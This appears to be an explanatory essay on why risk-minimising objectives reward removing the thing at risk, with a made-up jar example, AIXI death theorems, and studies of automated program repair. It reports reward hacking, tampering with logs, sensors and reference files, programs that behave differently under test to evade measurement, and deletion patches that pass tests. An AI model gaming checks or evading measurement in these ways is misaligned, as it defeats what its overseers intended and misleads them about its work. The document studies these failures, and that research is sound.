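# Why minimising a risk can mean removing the thing at risk, and how impact penalties try to prevent it

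## Objectives, risk measures and a running example

Engineers often state a safety goal as a number to keep low, such as accidents per year, deaths per thousand patients, or crashes per million runs of a program. Such a number is a *risk measure*. It adds up the expected harm to the things present, and its lowest and best value is zero. A machine that acts to lower a risk measure can protect people or objects from harm, but it can also get rid of them, because something that no longer exists adds nothing to the sum. To prevent this, researchers have mostly tried to rewrite the measure or to add an *impact penalty*, a term that makes the machine's score worse when it changes the world.

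Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with goals that sound harmless. An AI system told to "cure this person's cancer" could meet that goal by killing her and destroying all the cells in her body, since this would destroy the cancer too. A system told to "filter spam" could do so by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein think a weak system will probably do much what its owner intended, such as look for compounds that attack cancer cells or sort the incoming messages. The problem arises when the system is powerful enough to have other options.

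They also use the goal "make paperclips", where a powerful system takes over the Earth's resources to produce as many as it can. The harm there comes from making too much of something. The cancer and spam goals are to reduce something, so a system can achieve them by removing whatever the bad thing happens to, a shortcut that the paperclip goal lacks.

Whether an agent would choose removal depends on how removal scores against its other options. Removal is compatible with the goal, but so are many terrible acts that no sensible system would choose.

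### How an agent scores its options

The vocabulary for comparing scores comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions score well. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot, a program or a trading system. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, or as much of it as matters for the task. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, which assigns each state an action or a probability for each action.

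After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as R(x, u), a function of the state x and the action u. It also describes the cycle that most learning algorithms share, in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, observes the next state and the reward, and repeats.

Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual one is a discounted sum,

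r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward counts in full, a reward one step later counts at nine tenths, and a reward nine steps later counts at about 0.39. Discounting with γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. It also sets how far ahead the agent looks: at γ = 0 only the next reward matters.

The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An action can have a poor immediate reward and a high Q-value, as when a robot stops work to recharge its battery. Some impact penalties are calculated by comparing Q-values. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected sum.

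The *objective* is the number that designers build the agent to maximise or minimise. To make an agent minimise harm, they set its reward to minus the harm, so the highest total reward it can reach is zero.

### Objective and purpose

These definitions don't refer to what the designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a formal objective as an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent, and the attempt can fail.

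*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a small, real example. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues call an easy way of meeting an overly broad specification a "degenerate solution". When such a solution also has the best score available, it is a *degenerate optimum*. It meets the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

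The learning algorithm worked as intended, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification of the task. They add that a slight error in the specification may do no damage with a poor algorithm but a lot with a very good one, which can find an intricate solution that the poor one would miss. This fits Armstrong and Levinstein's remark about weak and powerful systems.

*Edge instantiation*, a 2016 wiki entry by Yudkowsky, argues that there is reason to expect the best-scoring solution to be a strange one. It draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an agent maximises some aspects of a solution, the aspects that the objective leaves free tend to end up at extreme values. One of Yudkowsky's examples is that optimising for as much human safety as possible will drive human freedom to zero. Yudkowsky presents the general claim as a hypothesis and supports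 it with thought experiments. An agent has no reason to push a free quantity to an extreme unless doing so improves the score. With a risk measure it often does, because the number of things exposed to harm is a free quantity, and lowering it lowers the sum.

### Ten jars and a crusher

A made-up case is small enough to check by hand. All its figures are inventions for illustration.

A robot looks after ten irreplaceable jars on a shaky shelf. Its objective is to minimise the expected number of broken jars in a year, and the official count comes from a breakage log. If the robot does nothing, each jar breaks with probability 0.2. It can pad the shelf, which lowers the probability to 0.05. It can also send all ten jars to the crusher, which the log records as "disposed" rather than "broken" for each jar. Expected values add up even if the jars tend to fall together, so the expected count is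 ten times the probability for one jar.

| Action | Chance of a "broken" entry, per jar | Expected breakages in the log | Expected jars intact after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Pad the shelf | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Send all ten to the crusher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is minus the number of breakages and the robot plans for a single year, the three Q-values are −2.0, −0.5 and 0, so the robot crushes the jars. Better padding would not change its choice unless the padding were perfect, in which case padding and crushing would tie.

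A longer horizon does not help either, because each jar that survives one year can break in the next. Suppose the log runs forever, the yearly odds stay the same for every surviving jar, and γ is 0.9. The discounted total of logged breakages is then about 7.1 for doing nothing, about 3.4 for padding, and still zero for crushing.

The log gets some comparisons right, which is part of what makes the problem easy to overlook. It ranks padding above doing nothing, as the owner does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact test for when a stand-in measure, or *proxy*, can mislead an agent. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the household. In that setting, a proxy is "hackable" exactly when it and the true reward rank two options in strictly opposite order. A proxy that ranks the attic and bedroom together above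 the kitchen is therefore hackable, because the pair is worth 2.5 and the kitchen alone is worth 3.

Applying the test to the jars shows that padding and crushing are a reversed pair. The owner prefers padding, which leaves 9.5 jars intact, to crushing, which leaves none. Ranked by the log, crushing comes out ahead, with 0 breakages against 0.5. Without the crusher, the two rankings agree on all the remaining options, so an owner who tried out the robot in a house without one would find nothing wrong with it.

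In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a source of harm, here the shaky shelf. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that an advanced AI system is safe enough, sets out the standard order of work, which is to eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, and decide how much residual risk to tolerate. Bolting the shelf to the wall would partly eliminate the hazard, and padding lowers the likelihood of harm. Crushing removes the *thing at risk*, the object whose harm the measure counts, and leaves the shelf as shaky as before.

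The paper's example of a residual risk is a nuclear plant, which cannot run without some chance, however small, of a radiological spill. People tolerate that chance because they want the plant. The robot has no comparable reason to tolerate 0.5 breakages, because its objective has no term for the value of a jar.

The thing at risk can also be a sum of money. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine an investor, Alice, who puts $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return with certainty, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. The trade doesn't change the spread of outcomes, so an assistant whose only objective is to reduce the spread has no reason to make it. A risk-averse assistant reduces or cancels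 the investment instead. Cancelling reduces the spread to zero but costs Alice $20 on average.

### Three ways to score zero

*Removal* is any act that takes the thing at risk out of the count and that the objective does not score as harm. In the jar example, crushing the jars and giving them to a neighbour are both removal, and they would score equally well.

Even a penalty meant to make agents safer can encourage them to remove the thing at risk. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising an agent's *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how far its possible actions could influence what happens next, in the hope that an agent with little influence will do little damage. But they note that an agent could lower its empowerment by destroying a vase, since it could then no longer break the vase later.

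A crushed jar is a broken jar by any ordinary standard, so it is fair to object that the robot has only exploited the log's poor categories. Improving those categories is one remedy. Still, the log worked as its owner designed it, and every entry in it was true.

The robot could also reach zero by tampering with the measurement. If it wiped the log or unplugged the sensor that feeds it, the count would stay at zero while jars kept breaking at the old rate. Amodei and colleagues describe an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes, and so might disable its vision or cover the messes with something opaque. A milder version of this has happened. Krakovna and colleagues report that an agent in a grasping task learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator into believing it had grasped the object.

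*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between these failures. It separates the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants, from the *observed* reward, which is the number the agent receives. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward, for example by rewriting the program that computes the number or distorting the information that program receives about the world. The definition excludes mere "gaming" of a reward function, so crushing the jars, which is gaming, does not count as tampering.

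The two failures can be hard to tell apart. If a jar falls and the robot sweeps up the pieces and enters "disposed", it has falsified the record, even though the entry looks the same as one for a crushed jar. But the failures need different repairs. A sealed sensor and a log that nobody can edit would stop the robot from wiping the count, but not from sending jars to the crusher, because the zero that follows is a correct reading.

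Doing nothing scores 2.0 in the jar example, the worst of the three actions, so a robot that only minimises breakages has no reason to stand still. An impact penalty gives it one, because an agent that changes nothing incurs zero penalty. Designers use such penalties to discourage *side effects*, changes to the world that the objective neither asks for nor counts. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments for safety problems, notes that most approaches of the time measured side effects against an "inaction" baseline, the state of the world if the agent had done nothing, so an idle agent matches it exactly.

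Armstrong and Levinstein accept that, under their own proposal, the AI will do nothing if the penalty has enough weight. In the jar example, padding the shelf reduces expected breakages by 1.5 and crushing the jars reduces them by 2.0. If the penalty for each action exceeds its reduction, the robot does neither, and two of the ten jars are expected to break by the end of the year.

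## Why an empty world scores zero

The breakage log is one case of a general formula. Let S be the set of things present, and let hᵢ be the harm that comes to thing i over the period that matters. The risk measure is

R = E[Σ hᵢ], with the sum running over every i in S.

E means expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Every hᵢ is zero or more, since harm cannot be negative. In the jar example, hᵢ is 1 if the log lists jar i as "broken" and 0 otherwise.

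R is a sum of terms that are each at least zero, so it cannot be negative. When nothing is present, the sum has no terms and R is zero. No policy can therefore score lower than one that leaves the world empty.

An agent does not have to go that far to profit. Taking away a single thing deletes one term from the sum, so R falls or stays the same, provided that the other things remain as safe as they were. (A jar that wedges its neighbours in place would be an exception.)

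### When removal wins

A floor at zero does not guarantee that an agent will go there. Removal beats every alternative when four conditions hold together:

- The agent's actions affect what is present.
- The objective does not score removal as harm.
- The agent can carry out the removal, and cheaply.
- Every policy that keeps the things leaves some risk.

Let m be the lowest risk that any policy reaches while keeping everything, and let c be the penalty for removing everything, in the same units. Removal scores c and keeping everything scores at least m, so an agent minimising its score prefers removal whenever c is smaller than m. For the jars, m is 0.5 and c is zero.

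If the agent cannot influence what is present, it can lower R only by making the existing things safer, as the owner intended. This is why the robot behaved well in a house without a crusher. Listing the ten jars on the first day and always summing over that list changes nothing on its own, because a crushed jar stays on the list with a harm of zero. The list helps only once somebody has decided how much harm to assign to a missing jar.

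Now suppose removal is penalised, with each crushed jar counting as k breakages. Crushing all ten scores 10k and padding them scores 0.5, so the robot pads if k is above 0.05. The threshold is higher over a longer period. If the log runs for ever and γ is 0.9, a padded jar adds about 0.34 discounted breakages to the score, so a penalty of 0.1 is too small to stop the robot crushing it. A penalty of 1 is always enough, because a jar can break only once. People can be harmed many times, so even a large one-off penalty for removing someone could be smaller than the harm that a long life would add to the score.

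The cost of removal matters less as the planning horizon grows, because the robot pays it only once, while anything it keeps could break in any year. If hiring the crusher costs the equivalent of 0.6 breakages, a robot that plans for one year will pad the shelf, because the figure for padding is only 0.5. If the same robot plans without end, the figure for padding rises to about 3.4, so it crushes the jars.

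The remaining condition fails if some policy keeps every jar perfectly safe. Keeping the jars and crushing them then both score zero, so any small cost of running the crusher makes keeping them the better choice. But this requires a risk of exactly zero, which is rare for anything that continues to exist.

### Rates, probabilities and caps

One possible fix is to minimise the rate of harm, which is R divided by the number of things present. Ten padded jars at 0.05 each have a rate of 0.05. If the robot crushes nine of them, the rate is still 0.05. This is an improvement on the count, because the robot gains nothing by destroying typical jars.

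With an empty shelf, however, the rate is 0/0, which has no value. Programmers often avoid the division error by returning zero, which gives the empty shelf a perfect score again. Other programs return "not a number", a special value for undefined results. Any test of whether "not a number" is lower or higher than an ordinary number comes out false. A program that keeps the lowest rate found so far, and replaces it only when it finds a lower one, will therefore choose the crusher if it examines the crusher first and pass over it otherwise.

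Even with the empty case fixed, an agent can lower the rate by discarding anything whose risk is above the average. Suppose a shelf holds nine sturdy jars, each with a 0.01 chance of breaking, and one fragile jar with a chance of 0.5. The expected number of breakages is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, so the average is 0.059. Discarding the fragile jar lowers the average to 0.01, although the other nine are exactly as safe as before. Padding that halved every jar's risk would only have lowered it to about 0.03. As the average falls, things that used to be below it can end up above it, so an agent that keeps discarding them will be left with only the sturdiest. A hospital could lower its deaths per thousand patients in the same way, by turning away the sickest.

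Adding sturdy things also lowers a rate. If the robot brings in ninety unbreakable tins that count as jars, the average on the mixed shelf falls from 0.059 to 0.0059, while the count stays at 0.59.

Risk can also be measured as the probability that at least one harm occurs. If the jars break independently, this is 1 minus the product of their chances of surviving. For ten padded jars, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. For an empty shelf, the product has no factors and equals 1 by convention, so the probability is zero.

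This measure can give an agent a stronger incentive to remove everything than the count does. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 jars, each with a 0.01 chance of breaking. The probability of at least one breakage is 0.99996. Halving every jar's risk lowers it only to about 0.993, and so does crushing half the jars. Careful work and partial removal therefore barely improve the agent's score, and nearly all of the possible improvement comes from removing the last few hundred jars. The contrast is sharper if the jars always fall together, because the probability is then the same for one jar as for a thousand, and removing jars improves the score only when none are left.

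| Measure | Nine sturdy jars and one fragile | Fragile jar discarded | Empty shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rate per jar | 0.059 | 0.01 | 0/0 |
| Probability of at least one breakage | 0.54 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.1 expected breakages | not met | met | met |

The last row treats risk as a constraint. The agent pursues some other goal and only has to keep R at or below a fixed cap. This is an improvement because it removes the reward for pushing risk below the cap. With a cap of 0.5, the original robot can pad the shelf and keep all ten jars. But an empty world satisfies every cap, so the outcome depends on how tight the cap is and what the other goal is.

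If the cap is lowered to 0.4 and the robot's other goal is to keep as many jars intact as it can, it has to crush two sound jars, because eight padded jars at 0.05 each use up the whole allowance. If its other goal is instead to save money on padding, it does equally well by crushing eight jars and leaving two on the bare shelf, at 0.2 each, or by crushing all ten. With a cap below 0.05, only an empty shelf qualifies.

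### An agent's own end

A theorem about agents that can end their own existence has the same structure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

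At each step AIXI expects a *percept*, an observation together with a reward. The probabilities it assigns to the possible percepts can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output and no procedure can exclude all of them. Mathematicians call such an assignment a *semimeasure*. If the agent gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other percept 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret this 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies at that step, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

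Their Theorem 5 shows what this death is worth to the agent. They take an environment with missing probability and build a second one by adding a "death-percept", which has a reward of 0 and exactly the missing probability. Once the death-percept arrives, it arrives at every later step too, so the agent has entered an *absorbing state*, one it can never leave.

Percepts that occur in both environments have the same probabilities in both, so they contribute the same amount to a policy's value. The second environment adds terms for the death-percept, but these equal zero because its reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and a value-maximising agent acts the same way in both. Such an agent values dying the same as an endless run of zero rewards, even though those rewards were not written into its model.

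Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that knows its true environment and can take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. That action has a value of 0 because no rewards follow it (Lemma 6). They assume that at least one other action has a value other than 0, which excludes cases with nothing to decide. If all rewards are zero or positive, this other action must have a positive value, so the agent avoids death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that gives the agent a chance of staying alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses death (Theorem 8).

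The proof of Theorem 8 requires rewards strictly below zero. An agent that could live for ever while receiving rewards of exactly zero would be indifferent between living and dying, just as perfect padding scores the same as the crusher.

Subtracting a constant from all of an agent's rewards can make it seek death instead of avoiding it. If every policy earns rewards forever, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers every total by 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the policies stays the same. The ranking can change when death ends the rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and living earns 0.5 per step. Living is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, and dying is worth 0. After the subtraction, living earns −0.5 per step and is worth −5. Dying is still worth 0 because there are no rewards after death to subtract from, so the agent now prefers to die. If the designer had included death in the model as an explicit state and lowered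 its reward to −1 too, dying would be worth −10 and the agent would still choose to live.

The reversal does not depend on AIXI's peculiar probabilities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of an agent in a small grid that receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, which ends the task. If the −1 is changed to +1, the optimal policy is to stay away from the goal. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy if all possible runs from a given state have the same length, but here the agent's choices determine how many rewards it collects. Programmers can also create the problem by accident. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, many implementations of imitation learning wrongly give the final state of a run a value of zero.

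Hutter has since offered another interpretation of the missing probability. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter pointed out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a program that stops producing output may have failed as a predictor without the agent having died. They write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. In their alternative interpretation, it represents the agent's ignorance. The agent considers every complete probability distribution compatible with its incomplete one, and values a policy by its lowest expected total among them. They calculate this with the Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to probabilities that do not add up to one.

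Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and ignorance readings give the same values when the possible rewards include zero and are never negative. The worst outcome after a break in the predictions is then a reward of 0 for ever, which is also the value of death. In other cases the values can differ. In their example, a cautious action earns 1 per step, and a risky one earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction each time. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always acting cautiously is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the ending means death. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is worth more on the ignorance reading. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, it is worth 4/3, because the agent assumes it will get at least 1 per step after the break, so the agent prefers the risky policy.

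Similarly, if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 for ever, so a break in the predictions becomes the worst prospect instead of the best. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers this worst case along with everything else, so it no longer reverses the ranking.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the missing probability in AIXI's beliefs as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst about it. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing their paper, Wyeth describes the paper as an early conference version without complete proofs. Their objection is about what the missing probability means, so it does not change the arithmetic for an agent whose rewards really do stop, or for a log that records nothing about a crushed jar.

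Applying these theorems to removal relies on a structural analogy. In both cases, one option is worth zero because the terms that would have made it negative are gone. But none of the theorems is about jars, patients or anything else in an agent's care, and the analogy fails in at least two ways.

One difference is that an agent can learn from removing an object but not from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the history it actually lives through, even when the true risk is positive, because it only ever observes that it has survived. A robot that crushes a jar is still there afterwards to see the score improve, so trial and error can teach it to remove things.

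The placement of the constant also matters. Adding 1 to the robot's yearly reward does not change the ranking if the robot receives it whether or not there are jars on the shelf. To change the ranking, the designer has to tie the constant to the jars, so that the robot loses it when a jar is gone. Rewarding the presence of jars in this way is one of the repairs to the measure.

The theorem can also apply to the robot directly. If its reward is minus the number of breakages, and rewards stop when it is switched off, then it scores zero by switching itself off. That is a higher score than it would get by padding the shelf, but the jars keep breaking at the old rate and nobody is looking after them.

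### Finding the crusher

An agent has to find the best-scoring option before it can choose it. Suppose the robot has 20 basic movements and only one sequence of five gets a jar into the crusher. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-movement sequences. A robot that tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.03% chance of finding the right one. With the same log and the same house, ten million random tries raise the chance to about 96%.

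Experiments have found this kind of sudden change. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied what it calls optimisation power, the range of policies an agent can effectively search, by changing model size, training length, and the available actions and observations. More capable agents tended to score higher on a flawed proxy and lower on the true reward. In four combinations of environment and flawed reward, the proxy rose rapidly at a threshold, while the true reward dropped and the agent's behaviour changed in kind. In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so neither checking that they usually agree nor extrapolating from weaker agents would have given much warning.

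*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that optimising a proxy can, under suitable assumptions, drive the true reward arbitrarily low if the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. A risk measure is such a proxy, because it depends on harm but not on the value of what exists.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to show how general the danger is. They consider any objective that scores only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold set between two reference levels. The first is the best expected value of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. They compare this to a humanoid robot with an untrained controller, which will fall over and lie there,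 useless but harmless. The second is the value obtained when a highly capable agent optimises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, since the agent would rearrange the world to pursue something arbitrary.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

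Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which an agent that knows the world could bring it about. That probability is averaged over the worlds that might be the real one, and p is the largest such average for any outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, applied here to two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold. The second's is the value of optimising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. D grows as this second probability approaches zero, that is, as good outcomes become harder to reach by accident.

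The limit is a product because the objective has to describe a long list of safe outcomes, since any one of them may turn out to be impossible in the real world. The list needs roughly 1/p entries. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose "outcome" is its entire future stream of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such stream might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of them.

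How alarming this is depends heavily on the numbers. With the threshold at 0.5, the second coin at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which would be no obstacle. If p is instead 10⁻²⁰, it requires about 29 million terabytes, and rarer safe outcomes would raise D and increase that figure further. The theorem does not establish how small p is in practice, or how rare safe outcomes are.

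It also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows the world and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, and that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and never updates it. It also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar outcomes. That last assumption is plainly false for jars, since anyone who knows that crushing ten is bad can guess that crushing nine is bad too. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that the amount of information needed would probably still be prohibitive, but leave more realistic kinds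 of generalisation to future work.

A further theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting capability. For any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within that budget and a degree of optimisation that together do better than the uninformed policy. The proof assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It does not identify which proxy to use or how hard to let the agent optimise it. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to systems that stop learning before deployment, since such systems may not be maximising any objective by then.

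These proofs don't depend on removing the thing at risk. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and has to keep the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. This reduces the number of outages without removing the grid, but it raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

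The 2026 paper adds a reason to doubt that listing exceptions will be enough. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch an objective once somebody has identified a failure, but think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. If the owner of the jars forbids the crusher, a capable robot could still sell the jars or put them out with the rubbish, and each of those would need its own rule as long as the log counts only breakages.

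## Cases in program repair and reinforcement learning

In *automated program repair*, software edits a faulty program until the program passes a set of tests. The program's functions are the things at risk, because each can fail, and the tests count the failures. The repair software can make the tests pass by correcting the faulty function or by removing it. When researchers publish the edits, others can check which happened.

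### Empty lists and missing files

GenProg, an early repair system, works by artificial evolution. It makes altered copies of the faulty program, runs the tests on each copy, and makes further copies of those that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

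The empty output passed because a list is out of order only if some number in it comes before a smaller one, and an empty list has no numbers. An empty shelf scores zero breakages for the same reason. A test that also checked whether the output held the same numbers as the input would have rejected the empty output.

In other repair experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave every program full marks.

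The sorting program removed what the test counted. The file-deleting program left its own bad output in place and removed what the test compared it with, so its perfect score was false. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, that is closer to tampering than to gaming, because the program interfered with the process that produced the score.

Two more of the anecdotes involve a quantity that an agent can reduce to zero. In one project, the researchers limited how much processor time a repaired program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept for ever, using no processor time but also doing no work.

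The other comes from Charles Ofria's research on small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. A rate of zero is never faster than the parent's, so they passed. Outside the test they kept copying at full speed, so this is a case of evading the measurement rather than real removal.

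In the repair cases, the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

### Patches that delete

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches of GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Each system starts with a program and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails because of the defect. It generates candidate patches and is supposed to accept only those that give the correct output on every test. GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, AE 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair all 24 of the defects it tried.

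Most of the accepted patches produced wrong output on the same tests used to accept them. Qi and colleagues trace this to "weak proxies", acceptance checks that never compare the program's output with the correct output. Some checked only that the program had finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. This was true of 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image-file library.

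The test script for the programming language PHP is written in PHP, and the repair system ran it on the patched version of the language. A bad patch could therefore break the script that was supposed to test it. The system also read only part of the exit code, so a patch could pass when the script crashed.

Qi and colleagues reran the patched programs and compared the outputs properly. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches, 44 of the 120 RSRepair patches they analysed, and 27 of AE's 54 passed every test. They call these patches "plausible" because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

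Nearly all the plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion. They had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or as inserting one command that makes the program leave a function or stop. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. The edits often looked more complicated, so Qi and colleagues had to work out what each one did.

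They built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how much of the repair systems' success deletion could explain. Kali can delete a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. They ran it on the same 105 defects, with the faulty test scripts corrected.

| System | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
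|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | none earlier | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

Kali matched or beat the other three systems on both plausible and correct patches, so GenProg's evolutionary search did no better on these defects than a program that only deletes code. Three of Kali's patches were correct, which shows that removing code is sometimes the right repair. For one PHP defect, all four systems found a correct patch.

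Often, one test exposes a defect in a feature that no other test uses. If the repair system deletes the part of the feature that the test exercises, the failing test passes and no other test starts to fail. A test suite works like the fixed list of jars in the previous section, because deleting a function does not shorten the list of tests. The suite therefore penalises the deletion only if a test needs the function in order to pass.

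Some of the deletions did serious damage. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The patches removed the check, reopening a security hole that let a remote attacker run code of their choice. Other patches left programs unable to do routine work such as decompressing files. Some removed the commands that free memory, which usually causes a slow leak but postpones the crash. Qi and colleagues note that human developers often do this too when a memory error is hard to fix.

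Adding tests did not lead GenProg to better repairs. Qi and colleagues added a test to expose each incorrect patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all incorrect. They added tests to catch those too, and the next run produced no patches.

They offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that GenProg could rarely have made a correct patch from the edits available to it. Another system, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have made only three of those patches. In the jar example, this would be like banning the crusher in a house with no padding. The other explanation is that the score gave the search little guidance. Most defects came with a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the tests but one, and only a patch that passed every test could score higher.

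*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found that more capable agents tended to earn less of the true reward, but GenProg shows that removal does not require a capable agent. Deleting a function takes one edit, while repairing it may take several that have to fit together, so a weak search may find a deletion that passes the tests before it finds a repair. Kali had only 1,476 to 1,699 candidate patches to try for the libtiff defects, so even a crude search could get through them all.

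### Repair agents in 2026

By 2026, agents built on large language models had replaced GenProg and its relatives. These agents read the source code, edit it and run commands over many steps. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on 213 security flaws in 32 real C and C++ projects. It moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code so that an agent could not simply reproduce a published fix from its training data.

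Each agent received the source code, an input that made the program crash, and a report from a *sanitizer*, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. Its instructions were to fix the underlying cause and keep the program working correctly. But its command for checking the fix only ran the program on the crashing input. Many earlier benchmarks used the same check to judge patches.

Shen and colleagues validated the patches in three stages:

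- They ran the original crashing input again.
- They ran other inputs that trigger the same flaw, which they had found by *fuzzing*, the automatic generation of large numbers of test inputs.
- They ran harmless inputs and required the program to raise no new memory errors, to give the same output as a correctly repaired version, and to pass the project's own tests.

An agent solves a task only if its patch stops all the crashes and also keeps the program's normal behaviour.

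| Agent and model | Original crash stopped | All related crashes stopped | Normal behaviour kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |

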